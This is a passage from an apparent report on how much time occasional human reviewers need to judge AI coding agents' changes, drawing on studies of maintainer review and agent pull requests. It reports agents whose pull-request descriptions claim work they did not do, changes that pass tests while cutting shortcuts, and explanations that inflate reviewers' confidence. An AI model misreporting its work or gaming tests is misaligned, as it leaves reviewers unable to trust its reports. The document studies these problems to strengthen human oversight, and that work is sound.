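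| The change's goal and the agent's choices | For each change | Inferred | Every change has its own |

The once-per-project entries probably understate how often the work must be repeated. An environment that worked in March may not build the program in June if the team has changed its tools, and the reviewer then spends part of the visit fixing it. If a convention has changed, the reviewer could also mistake an agent's correct use of the new one for an error.

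The maintainer largely determines how often a reviewer has to learn a new area. If the maintainer always sends changes to invoice calculation to the same reviewer, that person avoids much of the relearning, as long as the agent's work stays within that area.

### What a visit costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer spends 8 hours setting up, 12 on orientation, 3 learning a new area and 2 judging the change. Orientation here means learning the architecture, the conventions, the work process and which people know what.

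The first review takes 8 + 12 + 3 + 2 = 25 hours. If the reviewer returns every quarter, has lost half of the orientation each time and always meets a new area, each later review takes 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 hours. Four reviews then take 58 hours, an average of 14.5 each, and the reviewer spends only 2 hours of each review judging the change.

Suppose the reviewer comes 50 times a year, about once a week. They lose 5 per cent of the orientation between visits, which takes 0.6 hours to restore. They also meet a new area on every fourth visit after the first, or 12 times. The year's total is 25 + 49 × 2.6 + 12 × 3 = 188.4 hours, or about 3.8 hours per review.

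Halving one input at a time shows which matters most:

| Input halved | Average per quarterly review | Average per weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Setup | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| Orientation | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Share of orientation lost between visits | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| Learning a new area | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Judging the change | 13.5 | 2.8 |

Judging the change matters most for the weekly reviewer, but orientation matters most for the quarterly reviewer, who does all of it once and then repeats half on every later visit. How much the reviewer forgets is also the least certain input for quarterly visits. A reviewer who forgot nothing would average 10 hours a visit, and one who forgot everything would average 19. Notes that cut the loss from a half to a quarter would save 3 hours on each later visit, so they are worth writing if they take less time than that.

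The maintainer can further reduce the reviewer's time per change by saving up related changes. If the quarterly reviewer judges four changes in the same area on each visit, the first visit takes 31 hours and each later visit takes 17. That is 82 hours a year for 16 changes, or about 5 hours each. The drawback is that some changes wait for months, and the agent may build further work on them in the meantime.

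The 2-hour figure for judging a change applies only if the change needs little further discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations, found that people exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. An agent can often respond while the reviewer is still there, but a maintainer may not answer until after the reviewer has left.

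The example counts only time and assumes that three hours are enough to learn an area, which may not be true if nobody wrote down the reasons behind the code.

### The case for repeating little

A reviewer doesn't have to produce the code, and METR's contractors trailed maintainers by much less when judging solutions than when fixing issues. A reviewer can also run the program and ask a maintainer questions. If the accounting program's tests include an invoice that comes to exactly half a cent, a reviewer who knows nothing about the rule's history will still see from a failing test that it changed.

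Most review comments also seem to be about the change itself. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) used a program to search 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing code outside the change, and found them in only 6.5 per cent of comments. In one of these, a reviewer pointed out that a different function, already in the project, was more commonly used for the task the agent had documented.

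The program misses about 40 per cent of such comments on agents' pull requests, and nearly a fifth of those it flags are false alarms. Correcting for both errors gives a share of about 9 per cent. Reviewers who belonged to the project were no more likely than others to name outside code, which suggests that outsiders can find relevant code elsewhere in a project. However, Farrag identified members by a GitHub label, which only roughly indicates how well someone knows the code.

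Some common review comments require little knowledge of the project. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) found that 13 per cent of comments on agents' accepted pull requests concerned documentation and 11 per cent concerned style. The main topic was whether features worked correctly, and judging that can require much more knowledge of the project.

Counting comments has a limit here because reviewers comment only on what they notice. Someone who has never heard of the tax rule won't mention it. Farrag's program would also not count a maintainer's comment that "we round down for tax reasons", because it gives project context without naming any code.

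### The case for repeating a lot

Tests and questions help only if somebody wrote the right test or the reviewer thinks of the right question. Both are less likely when a change affects many parts of the program. New hires at Microsoft took longest to reach that breadth. In the worked example, a change that touches four new areas takes a returning quarterly reviewer 6 + 12 + 2 = 20 hours instead of 11.

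Agents' changes often serve more purposes than people's, but they do not necessarily touch more files. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 made by people. In the samples classified by purpose, 40 per cent of the agent's pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12 per cent of people's. The median pull request in both groups changed two files.

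Projects rejected 92 of the agent's pull requests, some for reasons that a reviewer could not discover by reading the change. In about 14 cases, the team had solved the problem another way or no longer needed the change. One pull request bypassed the project's mechanism for storing data. Another was technically correct but did not address the performance problems that mattered to the maintainers. A maintainer who asks for a review presumably still wants the change, so an occasional reviewer would see unneeded changes less often than these figures suggest, but they could easily miss something like the storage mechanism.

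Asking questions is also harder when an agent wrote the code, because the person who instructed it may not know the answers. In the experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices who used a coding agent submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. If the person who submitted the invoice change never looked at the old rounding rule, the reviewer has to find a maintainer who did.

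### What maintainers rejected after the tests passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides the best evidence on what tests leave to human judgement. Four active maintainers of three open source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models wrote for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check solutions to real software issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

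The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency, because when they reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they would have accepted only 68 per cent. It divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted scores 50 per cent. Without the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test pass rates.

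The 68 per cent means that maintainers would turn away about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so a reviewer who disagrees with a maintainer about a change isn't necessarily missing project context. Standards may have risen since those changes were accepted, though, and the maintainers had to judge without their usual automatic checks.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. METR did not have outsiders review the same changes, so the right-hand column below is an inference about what a skilled outsider could have seen.

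| Maintainers' reason | Could an outsider have seen it? |
|---|---|
| The change doesn't solve the issue, or has bugs | Often, by comparing it with the issue and trying cases that the tests leave out. Some cases require domain knowledge |
| It breaks other code | Sometimes, by running more tests or searching for code that depends on it. Untested dependencies require knowledge of the architecture |
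| The code is verbose or poorly written | Usually, from the change alone |
| It ignores the project's standards | Yes, if they are written down or clear from nearby code. Otherwise no |
| Other, with no reason recorded | Unknown |

METR puts verbose code and violations of standards in a single category called code quality. An outsider would probably catch most of the verbose code but fewer of the violations, so the study can't show what share of the rejections required knowledge of the project.

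An earlier METR exercise gives some idea of which problems outside reviewers can find. For *Research Update*, METR researchers reviewed 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made to two large open source projects and judged that none was ready to merge. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting or similar problems. Two had other quality problems, and one didn't correctly implement the task.

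People who don't maintain a project can therefore find many faults in an agent's work. But the researchers could compare each change with a human developer's solution to the same issue, and a reviewer of new work has no such solution. The researchers may also have missed faults that a maintainer would have caught.

The models in both studies are old, and each had only one attempt, without feedback. Today's agents probably have a much higher acceptance rate, so the kinds of fault are more informative than the figure of one half. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the main improvement was that changes that would have failed the tests now passed, with only quality problems remaining. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality. If agents continue to fix the faults that tests and skilled outsiders can detect, the remaining faults will increasingly be those that only someone with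 project context can detect.

### How people say they review, and what the records show

Experienced reviewers say they rely less on tests when AI wrote the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026). For human-written changes, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41 per cent). For AI-written changes, 24 per cent chose tests, and the most common reason was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through all the critical cases (55 per cent).

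This standard is hard for an occasional reviewer to meet, because reviewers have to know which cases are critical before they can reason through them. Only someone who knows the tax rule would see that a total ending in half a cent is critical. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context or domain constraints, more than any other difficulty. They were mostly worried about context the AI lacked, but an occasional reviewer may lack it too.

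When respondents couldn't settle a remaining doubt in time, about 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved it, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written change. Blocking is sensible for a reviewer who knows the project poorly, but it helps only if the reviewer notices something to doubt.

These are self-reports, and half of the respondents gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of change. In practice, many agent-written changes get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and AI alone had reviewed most of the rest. People helped review only about 16 per cent of all the pull requests.

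That low figure partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of other people's. The records omit anyone who read a change and merged it without leaving a review. Some of the human comments in the records are only instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check.

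### When the agent explains its own change

A returning reviewer could ask the agent that wrote the change to explain it and the surrounding code, which may be a quick way to find the relevant files and see how they fit together. But an agent that has misunderstood the project is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation. If it changed the rounding rule because it mistook the old one for a bug, it will say that it fixed a bug. That explanation describes the code accurately but would mislead a reviewer who doesn't know about the tax office.

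Most descriptions that AI coding agents write for their pull requests seem to roughly match the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 pull requests and found a clear mismatch in 1.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. The most common kind of mismatch was a description of work that the agent hadn't done. The method detected only 55 per cent of the mismatches in a test sample, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

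A reviewer can catch this kind of mismatch by comparing the description with the change, which requires little project context. Projects accepted 28 per cent of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The rounding example would pass this comparison because its description is accurate about the code and wrong only about the project.

Explanations can also make people more confident without improving their judgment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues showed 86 programmers small functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that specify what must be true of a result. Participants correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

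AI-written explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit. Participants did worse with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations raised their confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation. The functions were short enough to read in full, so participants had all the context. An occasional reviewer is less able to check an explanation and may depend on it more.

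*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), comes closer to that situation because its participants could not easily check the answers themselves. They were secondary-school graduates who judged AI answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, half of which were wrong. There were 25 people in each group, and each judged four right and four wrong answers. The study's accuracy figures imply the following rates:

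| What participants saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Only arguments on both sides made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of six percentage points could easily be chance. Even so, a smaller share of the answers people accepted were wrong with the one-sided argument (44 per cent) than with no argument (47 per cent).

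In this study, a second model wrote the arguments about the first model's answers. A reviewer could likewise ask another AI system to argue against an agent's change. This might expose a bug the agent missed, but not an unwritten tax rule.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports no correlation between how much participants trusted an AI reviewer and whether they followed its recommendation to accept or reject a change. The study didn't test whether the AI's explanations help people detect bad advice, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

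### Using an explanation as a list of things to check

A reviewer can avoid some of these problems by treating an explanation as a set of claims to check. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) recommends verifying the claims in an agent's visible reasoning that its change depends on. Some wording is itself a warning, such as "probably exact", which marks something the agent was unsure of and never checked, or "tests won't check", which can reveal a shortcut. In the rounding example, the claim to check is that the old rule was a mistake.

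The agent's work log can provide evidence that the agent's summary leaves out. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, compared 11 things reviewers need to know with what such a log records. The log directly covers only one: which agent and model made the change, and on what instructions. It partly covers most of the others, including why the agent made the change and which alternatives it abandoned. It can't supply specialised expertise at all.

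Estes and colleagues propose a short summary in which every item points to a step in the log. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as its own explanation, and would separate the project's tests from scripts the agent wrote for itself. It would also list search results the agent never opened. For example, if the agent searched for "rounding" and ignored a file about tax rules, the reviewer could see this and open the file. The researchers have not yet tested whether such summaries help people reject bad changes.

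In the example of quarterly visits, suppose an explanation halves the time needed to refresh the orientation and to learn a new area, but takes an hour to check. A later visit then takes 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5 hours instead of 11. An explanation can't recover an unrecorded reason for rounding down, but it can prompt the reviewer to ask whether anyone chose the old rule on purpose.
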